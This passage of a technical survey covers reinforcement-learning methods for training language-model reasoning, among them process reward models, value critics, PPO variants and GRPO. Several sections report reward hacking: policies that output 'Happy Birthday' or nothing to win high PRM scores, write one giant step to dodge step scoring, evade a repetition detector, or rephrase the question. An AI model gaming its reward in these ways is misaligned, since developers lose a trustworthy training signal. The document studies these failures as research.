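The PRM alone did about as well as the answer checker alone. On one of the tests, the PRM runs reached the same accuracy with about 30% as many updates. The mixed reward did best with all three policies. However, its 5-point lead over the answer checker with Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from AMC23, a test of 40 problems. On the other four tests, average scores for the three rewards ranged from 45.3 to 46.0. Cheng and colleagues report the best version of each policy saved during training, so any later decline would not show.

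With summed scores, training collapsed at update 25. With PURE and no answer checker, training was stable for more than 200 updates, but at update 270 the PRM's scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A discriminative PRM reads from left to right, so it can give a harmless opening a high score without detecting that no solution follows. Every run that relied only on the PRM eventually failed in this way. Using the answer checker on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

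A badly designed baseline caused another failure. In one version, the team subtracted the average step reward of the other rollouts at every remaining step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 and a one-step solution loses 0.1. The amount subtracted depends on how many steps the policy goes on to write, so it isn't a true baseline. The policy learned to write the whole solution as one very long step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to score.

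The mixed reward can fail too. When the team doubled the weight of the PRM's scores for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at update 365. Four updates earlier, the policy had started to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted. The PRM didn't catch them because its training data contained nothing similar. Withholding the reward from solutions flagged by a repetition detector didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

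### Process advantage verifiers: scoring by progress

Setlur and colleagues train a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict how much a step changes the success rate of a second policy, called the prover. The reward for step a after prefix s is

Qπ(s, a) + α Aμ(s, a),

where Qπ is the trained policy's success rate after the step, Aμ is the step's advantage under the prover μ, and α sets the weight of the second term.

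If the policy is its own prover, the reward is (1 + α)Qπ − αVπ, where Vπ is the success rate before the step. The Vπ term is a baseline, so the update differs from the one with outcome rewards only in size.

With a separate prover, the design deliberately changes the objective by giving each step credit only for its own progress. If a step also got credit for all later progress, its total credit would be the final reward minus the prover's success rate before the step, and the verifier would again add nothing on average.

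The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises the policy's success rate from 0.5 to 0.7. If the prover makes four attempts and always recognises a right answer, its success rate rises from 0.94 to 0.99. A prover that makes 32 attempts succeeds almost every time with or without the step, so the step appears to make no progress. On a harder problem, where the step raises the policy's success rate from 0.05 to 0.10, the four-attempt prover's rate rises from 0.19 to 0.34. This gain is larger than the policy's own, which makes the step easier to distinguish.

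PAVs raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy by 11% over its starting point, and that of a 9-billion-parameter policy by 15%. These gains were more than 7% larger than with outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies. When the reward was a strong prover's success rate, instead of the change in that rate, the policies learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a restatement, so every restatement scores highly.

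The PAVs stayed fixed throughout training and continued to help after the policy became better than the prover. One likely reason is that a prefix has the same success rate under a fixed prover regardless of which policy wrote it, so the labels remain correct. The verifier can still score unfamiliar text incorrectly. Setlur and colleagues expect updating the prover during training to improve the results further.

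### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a PRM

In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gave these reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training process.

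The team added that these failures don't show that PRMs can't produce good reasoning models. It also avoided ORMs for reasoning tasks, so the last objection applies to any learned reward. For general requests, which had no answer checker, it used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. Using the preference-based reward for longer could lead to reward hacking.

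The scale of training helps explain the concern about cost. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without worked examples of reasoning, went through 10,400 updates of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Labelling 1% of them by hand would cost about $130,000 at ten steps per rollout and $0.25 per label, and its long solutions would raise that cost because they have many more than ten steps. Its training instead rewarded correct answers and the required format, which raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

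### PRIME: updating the PRM with outcome labels

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues published in early February 2025, retrains the PRM at every iteration without any step labels. Their paper describes DeepSeek's as concurrent work that reached similar conclusions about the obstacles to using PRMs. PRIME gets round some of these with an implicit PRM, which needs only the outcome labels that the answer checker already produces for the policy. Each iteration works like this:

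1. Sample several solutions to each problem (four in the main run) and check their answers.
2. Drop problems that the policy nearly always or hardly ever solves.
3. Score every token with the implicit PRM, and update the PRM on the same solutions and their outcome labels.
4. Calculate advantages from the token rewards and outcome rewards separately, add them together and update the policy.

The policy and the PRM start from the same fine-tuned language model, so the PRM needs no separate training stage. Cui and colleagues report that this worked better than starting from a specially trained PRM, and that updating the PRM during training was essential.

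"Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" compared PRIME with outcome rewards alone on a 7-billion-parameter policy, using seven tests of mathematics and programming. After 240 updates, average accuracy had risen from 28.8% to 41.0% with PRIME and to 36.9% with outcome rewards. PRIME reached 43.9% after 592 updates. The paper reports a 2.5-times gain in sample efficiency, based on rewards during training. Test accuracy improved less steadily than those rewards, and PRIME scored 36.8% after 80 updates and 36.5% after 160.

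Because PRIME scores tokens, it also avoids the difficulty of defining a step. But it requires an answer checker for every problem, while PURE's mixed reward used one for only a tenth of them. The implicit PRM's labels come from the final answer alone, so they don't directly show when a right answer was reached by faulty reasoning. PRIME could also favour solutions of a certain length, because it subtracts an average reward at every token, much like the step-by-step subtraction that caused problems in PURE's experiments.

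*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* describes PRIME as applicable only to tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, although Cui and colleagues used the fraction of tests passed as the outcome for code. The later paper's method trains its implicit PRM on pairs of rollouts for the same task, so it requires only a judgement of which rollout did better.

### PRO-Step: using the scores offline

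Another way to limit reward hacking is to use the PRM only before training. Kim and colleagues' PRO-Step does this for agents that answer questions by searching documents. Steps are easy to define here because each search, and each piece of reasoning between searches, is separate.

The policy proposes several next steps from each partial solution, forming a tree. A generative PRM judges whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it. The method scores alternative steps by combining this verdict with the results further down the tree. Two alternatives whose scores differ by more than a set margin become a preference pair. Direct preference optimisation then trains the policy to prefer the better step. This avoids hundreds of updates in which the policy could adapt to the PRM's mistakes, although it can still learn any mistakes that are in the pairs.

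A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on 15,877 pairs, built using the PRM from 5,000 questions, gave exactly the right answer 34.5% of the time, averaged over five test sets. Building the pairs from final answers alone gave 32.7%, so the PRM contributed 1.8 points. Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, scored 32.0% with about 170,000 training examples, but its training method and data also differed.

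Preference pairs can also go out of date, because they describe choices the original policy faced. Kim and colleagues added pairs in which a model had rewritten steps using the PRM's feedback. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points, which they attribute to the rewritten steps no longer resembling how the policy normally searches and reasons.

### Process, outcome and mixed rewards in 2026

A PRM's score may largely repeat the outcome reward. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned PRMs on solutions by a 7-billion-parameter policy, where the reasoning and the final answer had been judged separately. The PRMs' scores followed the answers more closely than the reasoning. Correct answers reached through unsound reasoning scored about as well as fully sound solutions, while sound reasoning with a wrong answer scored almost as badly as solutions that were wrong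 throughout. The low scores for sound reasoning with a wrong answer may be reasonable if the last step contains a real error, but the high scores for unsound reasoning are a clear failure.

Wang and colleagues combine the outcome reward with a step reward that needs no step labels. They slightly alter the policy's internal representation of a step and reward the step if the predicted answers stay nearly the same. Because an uninformative step could also give stable predictions, they add a second term that rewards representations that keep their strength under the same changes.

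Step rewards look much better when they come from reference solutions. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K with GRPO. Their process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and two measures of reasoning on 45 of them.

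| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Average difference from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – | – |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |

The process reward gave the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning, and its solutions were furthest from the reference length despite the penalty. The paper's abstract contradicts these figures by describing the reasoning under the process reward as better than under outcome rewards. The mixture with 10% outcome reward was 2.6 points less accurate than the process reward and had the most valid reasoning, though 45 questions are too few to measure this precisely. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted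 in the mixture that scored 49.3%, but with only one result for each mixture, that score could also be due to chance.

GRPO gave every token in a solution the same advantage, so the process reward was a more detailed grade for the whole solution, and the experiment doesn't test step-level credit assignment. Such a grade is useful for a weak policy, because solutions in a group can differ in how many steps are right even when all their answers are wrong. The reward came from trusted reference solutions, so it avoids the labelling errors of a learned PRM, but it can reject a valid solution that uses another method.

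The unsupervised PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues worked better than an answer checker as a reward for training a small policy, but a larger policy eventually exploited it. All the policies trained with step rewards in these studies had 9 billion parameters or fewer, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that developers should judge PRMs by their effect on policy learning. Testing that effect at DeepSeek-R1's scale would be most relevant to DeepSeek's objections.

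## Training a value critic with the policy, or dropping it

A value critic is less open to reward hacking than a PRM because it normally supplies a baseline rather than a reward. It is hard to make accurate because it has to predict the success rate of a policy that changes with every update, and it learns from rollouts that each end in a single right or wrong answer. Many developers have dropped the critic and compare several rollouts of the same problem instead. Others kept it, worked out why it was failing, and got better results.

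### How PPO uses a critic

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is the best-known algorithm for training a language model with a critic. At each update, it samples rollouts, estimates each token's advantage, and makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. It also limits how far one update can move the policy. With the common limit of 20%, if a token has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.30, raising its probability above 0.36 does not improve the training objective any further.

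The critic is a second network, usually a copy of the initial policy or of a reward model, with a layer that outputs one number in place of the layer that predicts the next token. In the simplest version, training reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction at each token and the reward the rollout later received, which teaches the critic to predict values, as the first section explained.

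Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed the standard way to turn these predictions into advantages. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the change in value at each step,

δt = rt + V(st+1) − V(st),

where V is the critic's prediction, st is the prefix before step t and rt is the reward for step t. In reasoning tasks the only reward usually comes at the last step, and the value after that step is 0 because there is nothing left to earn. The advantage is

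At = δt + λδt+1 + λ²δt+2 + …,

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The full formula also has a discount factor, which developers usually set to 1 for language models.

Suppose a three-step solution ends in a wrong answer and gets a final reward of 0. The critic predicted 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 before the three steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the step | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
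| Advantage, λ = 0 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | −0.46 | −0.69 | −0.2 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

At λ = 0, each step's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction over that step. At λ = 1, the changes from that step onward add up to the final reward minus the value before the step, so the critic serves only as a baseline. In this rollout, the first step raised the predicted chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, but the solution later failed. With a reward of 0 for failure, the step's advantage is 0.2 at λ = 0 and −0.5 at λ = 1. If the step was good, the developer has to trust the critic's predictions for it to receive credit.

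Setting λ to 1 still gives the right credit on average. If 70% of rollouts succeed after this first step, the step's advantage is +0.5 in those rollouts and −0.5 in the rest, which averages +0.2. But estimating that average takes many rollouts, while λ = 0 gives +0.2 from a single rollout.

Setting λ = 0 is risky when the critic is wrong. If the true value after the first step is 0.4 rather than the critic's estimate of 0.7, the step is harmful, but λ = 0 rewards it every time. With λ = 1, its advantage would average −0.1, as it should. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of bias worse than noise because collecting more samples doesn't remove it.

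### Why the critic needs so much fresh data

Because values change with the policy, PPO trains the critic and the policy on the same new rollouts, then discards those rollouts. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sets the critic's learning rate to twice the policy's to help the critic keep up with the policy.

The policy benefits from fresh data too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct solutions sampled from either the original model or its current version. The results were similar early in training, but sampling from the current version worked clearly better later, when the two versions differed more.

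Each rollout also carries little information for a critic. A 10,000-token rollout provides 10,000 prefixes, but they all get the same label, 0 or 1. A batch of 512 such rollouts has over 5 million labelled prefixes and only 512 outcomes. Estimating a value near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 continuations from the same prefix. The critic normally gets one, because two long rollouts seldom share more than their opening words. Its estimate for each prefix therefore has to rely on the outcomes of similar prefixes.

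A second large model also takes a lot of memory and compute. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser at 112 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 32-billion-parameter critic needs 512 gigabytes, or at least seven 80-gigabyte GPUs. The critic must process every rollout once to predict values and again for its own training.

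*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) counts up to four large models in a PPO run: the policy, the critic, a reward model, and a fixed copy of the original policy that keeps the new one from drifting too far. An answer checker can replace the reward model, but PPO still needs the critic.

### VinePPO: testing the critic and replacing it

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked how accurate PPO's critic is. They trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH, after an extensive search for good PPO settings. The critics were well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which was between 0.7 and 0.9. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

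The team then sampled 256 continuations from each step of a solution and treated their success rate as the true value. For the larger model on MATH, the critic did poorly in three ways:

- Its predictions were seldom within 0.05 of the true value early in training, and this share rose to only 65%.
- When the team sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the critic picked out the best one barely more often than chance for most of training.
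- Its errors grew towards the end of a solution. The team suspects that the critic had memorised common openings and couldn't generalise to the more varied steps that followed.

High explained variance doesn't rule out such failures. Suppose two possible next steps have values of 0.88 and 0.92 on an easy problem, and two others have values of 0.08 and 0.12 on a hard one. A critic that predicts 0.9 for both steps on the easy problem and 0.1 for both on the hard one explains over 99% of the variance, but its predictions can't be used to pick the better step on either problem.

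VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling:

1. Sample a rollout from the policy and split it into steps.
2. Sample nine continuations from the start of each step and average their rewards.
3. Subtract the average before a step from the average after it to get the step's advantage. For the last step, use the rollout's actual reward as the value after it.
4. Give every token in the step that advantage, update the policy with PPO's usual rule, and discard the continuations.

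This is Monte Carlo labelling with the current policy as the completer, and each label is used for only one update. One of the paper's examples gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and asks for g(4). The solution sets out to find f(4) when it should solve f(x) = 4. That step gets an advantage of −0.6, and every later step gets 0 because by then the policy almost always fails.

Values estimated from nine continuations are somewhat noisy. In another example, a correct line that simplifies 2 × 7/7 to 14/7 gets −0.3 and the next line gets +0.4. Much of this swing could be chance, because the standard error of a value near 0.5 is about 0.17.

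Even so, VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. Nine continuations can't estimate a value of 0.5 that closely, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most prefixes must therefore have been nearly certain to succeed or fail. This fits the team's finding that most steps hardly change the chance of success.

VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods that don't use reinforcement learning on both datasets and with both models, and its lead was larger on MATH. At the same accuracy on training problems, it also solved more of the test problems. The table compares its resource use with PPO's on MATH.

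| | 1.1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per update, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per update, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in updates needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Reported reduction in total time | 3.0-fold | 1.51-fold |

The average update times imply a saving of only about 1.9-fold for the smaller model but match the reported figure for the larger one. Increasing the continuations per step from one to three to nine made each update slower but shortened training overall.

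Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute VinePPO's lead over PPO to more accurate values, but the two methods also use values differently. PPO worked best in these experiments at λ = 1, where randomness in every later step adds noise to each advantage. VinePPO avoids much of this noise by comparing the values just before and just after a step, as GAE does at λ = 0. Accurate values keep this comparison from introducing much bias, but some of the gain may come from the lower noise rather than from the accuracy itself.

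The solutions in these experiments were at most 1,024 tokens long. Sampling nine continuations per step for the 30,000-token, 200-step solution in the earlier sampling example would take about 27 million tokens, or 900 times the length of the solution itself, so VinePPO in this form is impractical for models that reason at length.

### Why PPO collapsed on long solutions

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, kept the critic and looked for the causes of its errors. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) When they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary PPO, its solutions soon became much shorter and its accuracy on AIME problems fell. Length did not affect the answer checker's scores, so they looked for the cause in the advantages.

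One cause was that the critic started as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers, so it gives low scores to text that stops early and higher scores as the answer nears its end. When PPO treats these scores as values, nearly every token appears to make progress. GAE adds up the false gains that follow each token, so the earliest tokens get the largest advantages, and this led the policy to produce shorter answers.

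The other cause was λ = 0.95, a common setting from simulated robotics and video games. When λ is below 1, PPO usually trains the critic on a mixture of the final reward and the critic's own later predictions. The final reward's weight at token t of a T-token solution is λ^(T−t). With λ = 0.95, this weight is about 0.6% at 100 tokens from the end and practically zero at 1,000. Over most of a long solution, the critic therefore learned almost entirely from its own predictions rather than from whether the answer was right.

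Yuan and colleagues changed PPO in two ways and called the result value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). First, they froze the policy and trained the critic on the final rewards of the policy's rollouts until the critic's error was low. Pretraining the critic for 100 updates worked better than for 50 or 150. Second, they used λ = 1 to train the critic but a lower λ to calculate the policy's advantages. The table shows accuracy on AIME with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

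| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| PPO with value pretraining | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| GRPO | no critic | – | 35.8% |

The paper's introduction reports an improvement over PPO from 5.6 to 49.0, but that compares a run limited to 8,000 tokens with one limited to 16,000. At the higher limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%. The two methods scored almost the same on graduate-level science questions and programming problems, perhaps because most of the training data was mathematics.

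A policy λ below 1 helped here, whereas λ = 1 worked best for Kazemnejad and colleagues. In training on human preferences, Ahmadian and colleagues found that rewards fell steadily as λ decreased. Pretraining the critic may explain the difference, because predicted values are safer to rely on when the critic is better. Long solutions also make the final outcome a noisier signal of whether any one token helped.

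Yuan and colleagues argue that using separate λs adds no bias, however inaccurate the critic is. This holds for the value PPO subtracts as a baseline. But when λ is below 1, the critic's later predictions also replace part of the final reward, and Schulman and colleagues point out that these predictions bias the update if the critic is wrong.

### VAPO: a λ that depends on length

*VAPO*, from the same company, ByteDance, followed a month later. It kept both of VC-PPO's changes and set the policy's λ separately for each solution:

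λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length in tokens).

The weights in GAE fade over a span of about 1/(1 − λ) tokens. At λ = 0.95, the span is 20 tokens for a solution of any length. The new formula makes it 5% of the solution, which is 50 tokens for a 1,000-token solution (λ = 0.98) and 500 for a 10,000-token one (λ = 0.998). The final reward now affects earlier tokens more, but its weight at the first token is still only about two billionths. Advantages throughout the first half of a solution depend almost entirely on the critic, as before.

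VAPO also includes four changes unrelated to the critic. Yue and colleagues removed each of the seven changes in turn, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO.

| Change | What it does | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | Trains the critic for 50 updates before the policy starts to change | 11 |
| Separate λs | Trains the critic at λ = 1 | 33 |
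| Length-dependent λ | Lets the final reward reach further back in long solutions | 45 |
| Higher upper limit | Lets an update raise a token's probability by up to 28% instead of 20% | 46 |
| Equal weight per token | Stops tokens in long solutions from counting for less | 53 |
| Imitation | Adds ordinary fine-tuning on the correct rollouts | 54 |
| 16 rollouts per problem | Replaces single rollouts on 16 times as many problems | 55 |

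The critic-related changes had the largest effects, and without value pretraining VAPO collapsed much as ordinary PPO had. VAPO beat two critic-free methods on the same base model, GRPO, which scored 47 in DeepSeek's own run, and its refinement DAPO, which scored 50. It matched DAPO's score with 60% as many updates. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61.

VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO reflects more than its critic. For example, VAPO uses an imitation term that DAPO lacks, and without it VAPO scored 54, only four points ahead. On a 30-problem exam, that is a small gain for adding a second 32-billion-parameter model. VAPO also samples 16 rollouts per problem, so it still needs the repeated sampling that critic-free methods rely on.

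Keeping a critic doesn't guarantee better results. Yue and colleagues report that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an earlier project that used PPO with the observed rewards in place of GAE, only matched critic-free methods.

### GRPO and RLOO

*DeepSeekMath* proposed GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to avoid a critic as large as the policy. The paper also notes that a critic is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one earns a reward. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts to the same problem, with rewards R1, …, RG, and gives every token in rollout i the advantage

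Ai = (Ri − mean of R1, …, RG) / (standard deviation of R1, …, RG).

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, compares each rollout with the average of the others:

Ai = Ri − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1).

If two of eight rollouts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO gives the right ones an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. RLOO gives them +0.86 and −0.29.

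GRPO includes each rollout in its own baseline, which biases its estimate, as Kazemnejad and colleagues point out. This is harmless by itself, because Ri minus the group average is always (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it gives more relative weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts agree. With eight rollouts per problem, the absolute advantages for a problem with one right answer add up to 66% of the total for a problem with four right answers under GRPO, compared with 44% under RLOO.

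Ahmadian and colleagues argue that preference training doesn't need a critic for partial answers. Only complete answers earn a reward there, and updates are less noisy than in training from scratch because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their tests, judges preferred answers from a simple method without GAE to PPO's, with win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher. The tasks were summarisation and chat, so these results don't show whether evaluating partial answers matters in a solution thousands of tokens long.

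*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that critic-free methods were still widely used for reasoning in 2026. But S3AC and three other methods from that year, GenAC, ICVL and RFPO, are attempts to repair the critic.

### Crediting steps without a critic

In their basic forms, GRPO and RLOO give every token in a rollout the same advantage, so they do not address credit assignment. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a PRM scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores that follow it. This gives different steps different credit, but it brings back the PRM and the risk of reward hacking.

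VinePPO estimates values by sampling continuations from every step of a solution. Segment-level methods, such as SPO from Shan and colleagues, sample them from only a few points, each the start of a longer segment. If the 30,000-token solution had ten segments instead of 200 steps, nine continuations from the start of each would take about 1.5 million tokens, down from 27 million. That is still about 50 times the length of the rollout, and all the steps in a 3,000-token segment, sound or faulty, would get the same advantage.

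Repeated-state methods such as GiGPO avoid this extra sampling by comparing rollouts that pass through the same state. If three rollouts of a shopping agent reach the same product page and only the one that clicks "buy" succeeds, the comparison shows which action was better. Shan and colleagues note that such repeats occur when training agents over several turns but not in language-model training generally. Two written solutions rarely share their first hundred words, even when they use the same argument.

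*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a group's average reward estimates the value only at the start of a solution, so it is the wrong baseline after a step that makes success more or less likely. The method reorders the terms in GAE so that each token's δ also updates the tokens before it, with weights of λ, λ² and so on. It has no critic to compute δ, so it uses GRPO's advantage instead.

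That advantage is the same at every token. Before PPO's limit on updates applies, token k of a T-token rollout therefore gets GRPO's advantage multiplied by

1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−k).

At λ = 0.99, this factor is about 100 for most of a long solution and falls to 1 at the last token. The factor depends on a token's position but not its content, so at any given position GRPO-λ applies the same factor to a sound step as to one that ruins the solution.

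Parthasarathi and colleagues report an average gain over GRPO of more than 3 points on five mathematics tests, and 4.5 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, with no significant increase in training time. All the other weightings they tried also beat GRPO, including one that gives less weight to the first tokens instead of the last. This suggests that the gain doesn't come from finding the steps that mattered.

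The paper also bounds the error in GRPO's baseline, claiming that the value at a later token can be lower than the value at the start by at most the probability that a rollout has ended by then. This bound can hold on average over prefixes but not for every prefix, because one early mistake can cut the value from 0.5 to 0 long before any rollout has ended.

### What critic-free training costs

Without a critic, the baseline has to come from other rollouts of the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO saves the memory needed for one model but often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods. These samples also train the policy, so they aren't pure overhead. VAPO did better with 16 rollouts per problem than with the same total number of rollouts spread over more problems, even though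 it had a critic.

Long reasoning also slows down GRPO, because it can't calculate any advantages until every rollout in the group has finished. If seven rollouts take 5,000 tokens and the eighth takes 30,000, GRPO can't use the other seven until the eighth is done.

When the rollouts in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If each of the G rollouts in the group succeeds independently with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

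| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Learning from the hardest problems therefore takes the most computation. DAPO discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward and samples more, but as Shen and colleagues point out, it must generate these groups before it can discard them. A critic can still assign different advantages to different tokens in these rollouts, though the advantages are useful only if the critic's predictions are accurate.

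Some critic-free methods avoid groups. They sample one rollout per problem and use the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. This removes the wait for the slowest rollout in each group, but the baseline doesn't reflect how hard each problem is. If half the batch is right, a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.5 whether the policy solves that problem 95% of the time or 5%.

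## Finding why a value critic fails and repairing it

An accurate critic would give each problem its own baseline and each step its own credit, using only one rollout per problem. In practice critics are seldom accurate enough, and in 2026 four teams proposed four reasons. The critic may do too little computation for each prediction, lack information that would make the prediction easier, or learn from too few long, correct solutions, or the problem may be in the policy's updates rather than the critic. Each team's repair improved its own results, but the explanations are not all compatible.

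### Measuring a critic

Explained variance is the cheapest check, because training already produces everything it needs. If R is the final reward and V the critic's prediction, explained variance is

1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R).

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show why zero is the natural dividing line. Let A be the variance of the critic's errors, B the variance of the true values, and N the variance that comes from chance in how the policy continues. Explained variance then equals

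(B − A) / (B + N).

When a critic's explained variance is below zero, its errors vary more than the returns it is supposed to predict, so subtracting the average reward would give less noisy advantages.

The formula also implies that even a perfect critic rarely has an explained variance of 1. If half of all prefixes have a value of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, then B is 0.16 and N is 0.09, so a perfect critic explains only 64% of the variance. Explained variance is therefore useful for tracking one critic over time, but a poor way to compare critics on different problems.

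Pan and colleagues' method, EVPO, turns the dividing line into a training rule. It uses the critic as the baseline when the critic's explained variance on a problem's rollouts is positive, and the average reward otherwise. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, EVPO's best success rate was 60.4%, compared with 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO. On mathematics it reached 41.6%, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO, though each figure covers only 32 problems. EVPO calculates explained variance separately for each problem. If it were calculated over a mixed batch, a critic could get a positive result just by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, which a group average already does.

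A more direct check is to sample many continuations from one prefix and compare their success rate with the critic's prediction. This takes a lot of compute. To test one critic, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, sampled 128 to 256 continuations at 19 points in each of 64 rollouts, for a total of at least 155,000. With fewer continuations, the measured success rates are noisy and even a perfect critic appears to make errors. With 16 per prefix, this noise can raise the mean squared error by up to 0.016.

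The clearest test of whether a critic can assign credit is how well it ranks rollouts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, truncated 1,024 rollouts at different lengths and measured how often their critic scored a rollout that ended correctly above one that didn't, where a rate of 0.5 is chance.

| Tokens read | Rollouts from any problems | Rollouts from the same problem |
|---|---|---|
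| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 |

After 256 tokens, the critic does very well on the overall measure but barely predicts which attempts at a given problem will succeed. Differences between problems account for 99.6% of the variation in its scores at that point. The figures in the right-hand column are less precise than those in the middle one because only 46 of the 128 problems had both right and wrong rollouts.

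Across nine saved versions of this critic, explained variance had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the critic ranked attempts at the same problem. But in the VinePPO experiments, critics with high explained variance picked the best next step barely more often than chance. A developer can use explained variance to monitor a training run, but should test the ranking directly before trusting the critic to judge steps.

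### Too little computation for each prediction

Shan and colleagues argue that an ordinary one-pass critic can't do enough computation to predict values well, because it applies a fixed number of layers to each token and then outputs a number. Some calculations need more consecutive steps as the input gets longer, and complexity theorists widely believe that no network of fixed depth can perform all of them. Computing the values in some artificial decision problems requires such calculations. A model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps by writing more text.

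This theory concerns the worst case and doesn't show that the values of real mathematical solutions are that hard to compute, so the team also ran an experiment. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained one-pass critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten runs at each size. Larger critics made about the same errors as smaller ones, and the errors varied sharply between runs at every size.

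Their own method, GenAC (generative actor-critic), uses a critic that reasons in writing before it predicts. The team built it in three stages:

1. Have GPT-5 write analyses of partial solutions, and fine-tune the critic to imitate them.
2. Freeze the policy and train the critic by reinforcement learning. For a prediction v and final reward r, the critic's own reward is 1 − (r − v)².
3. Train the policy and the critic together.

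The second-stage reward encourages the critic to predict the actual probability of success. If a prefix leads to a right answer 70% of the time, a prediction of 0.7 receives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for a prediction of 1.

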